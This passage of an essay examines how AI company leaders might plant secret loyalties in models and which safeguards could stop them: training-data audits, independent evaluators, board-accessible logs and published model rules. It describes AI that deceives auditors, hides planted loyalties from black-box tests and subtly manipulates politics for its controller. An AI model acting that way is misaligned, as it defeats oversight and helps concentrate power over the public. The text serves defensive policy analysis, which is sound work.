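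Some readers thought the AI's methods in the story were too gentle to work. They argued that slightly favourable news coverage and a few badly timed mistakes by rivals might make someone ten times as likely to gain such power, but this would only raise a chance of one in a thousand to about one in a hundred. Social media companies already influence what people see, and they don't seem able to put whomever they like in power. Others replied that millions of copies of an AI with exceptional political skill, all working towards the same end, would be much more persuasive than a biased news feed. The sceptics largely accepted this for AI far better at politics than any human, so the disagreement is mostly about how capable AI will become and how soon.

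Secrecy would also be hard to maintain. Davidson told Filan that someone might invent a better test five years later, run it on a stored copy of the system and discover what the company's leaders had done. The leaders might not know until late whether they could get away with it, and that risk might deter them.

The chief executive would also have to trust an AI that he had made good at deceiving people. Filan argued that even a leader who was 95% sure of its loyalty should hesitate, because that leaves a one in twenty chance of handing power to the AI itself. Davidson was less reassured. He thought a company could keep some tests that the AI had never learned to pass, and that leaders willing to release a risky AI anyway might not see much extra danger in making it loyal to them. He agreed that leaders who worried about losing control of AI would be slower to spread it through the army or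 government.

### Safeguards inside AI companies

**Audits for hidden loyalties.** Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that auditors who could only question the test models mostly missed the loyalties planted in them, while checks of the training data revealed those loyalties. The models were much smaller than the leading ones, but the result supports Forethought's advice to let independent auditors see a system's training data and inner workings.

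According to *Previous goals*, an archive of Anthropic's roadmap, the company assesses how well its models follow its published rules by examining both their internal workings and their behaviour. It also used to check a sample of training data against those rules, but by October 2026 it had stopped doing so routinely because the check found nothing that its other reviews had missed.

That is a reasonable way to treat a check for ordinary mistakes, but less so for a check against tampering. Tampering should be very rare, so a good check would find nothing in most years and might still deter someone from attempting it. The old check was also meant to catch problems that Claude itself could detect, and Forethought warns that an AI auditor might share the hidden loyalty it is looking for.

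Auditors who work for the company also find it hard to investigate its chief executive. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to its models and internal information than outsiders usually get. This is probably its most useful recent step against misconduct by senior leaders, provided the evaluators can report their findings to the board.

Forethought recommends that no one have sole use of the most powerful AI, and that security rules apply even to the most senior executives. This could mean requiring several founders to approve any use of a system without its normal restrictions. Davidson also told Filan that companies should separate the team that shapes a model's values from the team that tests it, because the two could more easily hide a loyalty in the model if they worked together.

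AI companies already share access to some extent. In 2025, according to Forethought, their employees could use models with few safety restrictions, and the public got more restricted versions some months later. But companies could end this practice at any time. Wider access also adds risk, because each additional user could misuse the system or help someone steal it.

Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular version of a model. This could reveal that somebody had secretly replaced the approved version, but not whether the approved version was itself loyal to someone.

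**Logs open to the board.** Anthropic also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people or other AI. It calls this an "eyes on everything" state, which was still a goal in early December 2026.

Such records would protect the other founders only if the chief executive could not edit them or control who read them. Otherwise they could strengthen his position, because he could use them to see what everyone else was doing. Directors would also need their own technical staff, and probably AI from another supplier, to search so many records without relying on the people they were checking.

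Ferreira and Li offer some support for giving boards this kind of evidence. In their model, it makes no difference if the board sometimes discovers a problem by itself, because the chief executive loses nothing by having kept quiet. They note that she would have more reason to speak up if the board could prove she had hidden something and penalise her under her contract. They leave this out of the model because such problems are hard to define in advance, but reliable logs might make concealment easier to prove.

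The leading companies publish rules on whom their models should obey. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, quotes a passage in which Anthropic says Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". This is close to the rule that Forethought asked for.

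OpenAI has published a similar document, the *Model Spec* (2025), which it reorganised in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it includes public promises about how the company trains and runs its models. One is that OpenAI will never use its own hidden instructions to make ChatGPT deliberately less objective.

Many companies have also published safety policies, but these mostly don't address how a company's own leaders might use AI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a policy, including Meta and xAI. The policies METR first studied set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. A policy can do that well without limiting what a chief executive may ask an AI to do.

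The companies also write these rules and can rewrite them. Lawfare criticised Anthropic for borrowing the language of constitutions while keeping ultimate authority over Claude. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can change its safety policy at any time, so outsiders have to rely on trust. He accepted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it was too early to make the constitution hard to amend. But a rule that limits the chief executive offers little protection if he can change it alone.

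The published rules may not cover every model. In a goal it has since retired, Anthropic described extending its checks to models used only inside the company as future work. The chief executive in the AI Futures Project's scenario relied on such an internal model, and the group suggests requiring every sufficiently powerful AI to follow the published rules.

A ban on illegitimate power would also leave many founder disputes unsettled, because most of the moves in them are legal. If a chief executive asked an AI how to reorganise a department so that a rival would have less to do, the request would look like a normal management question. Forethought points out that even building a secret loyalty into an AI might not break the law, so the rules would have to forbid it separately. They would also have to cover what the AI does when two people claim to be chief executive, since carrying on as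 before would favour whoever already had access to it.

A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought thinks they are still worth having, partly because some people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came along. Some protections are harder to remove because they are in contracts with governments, or because other powerful people would lose out if they were removed. People also have good reason to agree to limits while none of them knows who will end up in control. Anthropic's seven founders may still be in that position, but Musk and Zuckerberg can each already outvote everyone else at their companies, so they have less to gain from limits that would apply mainly to them.
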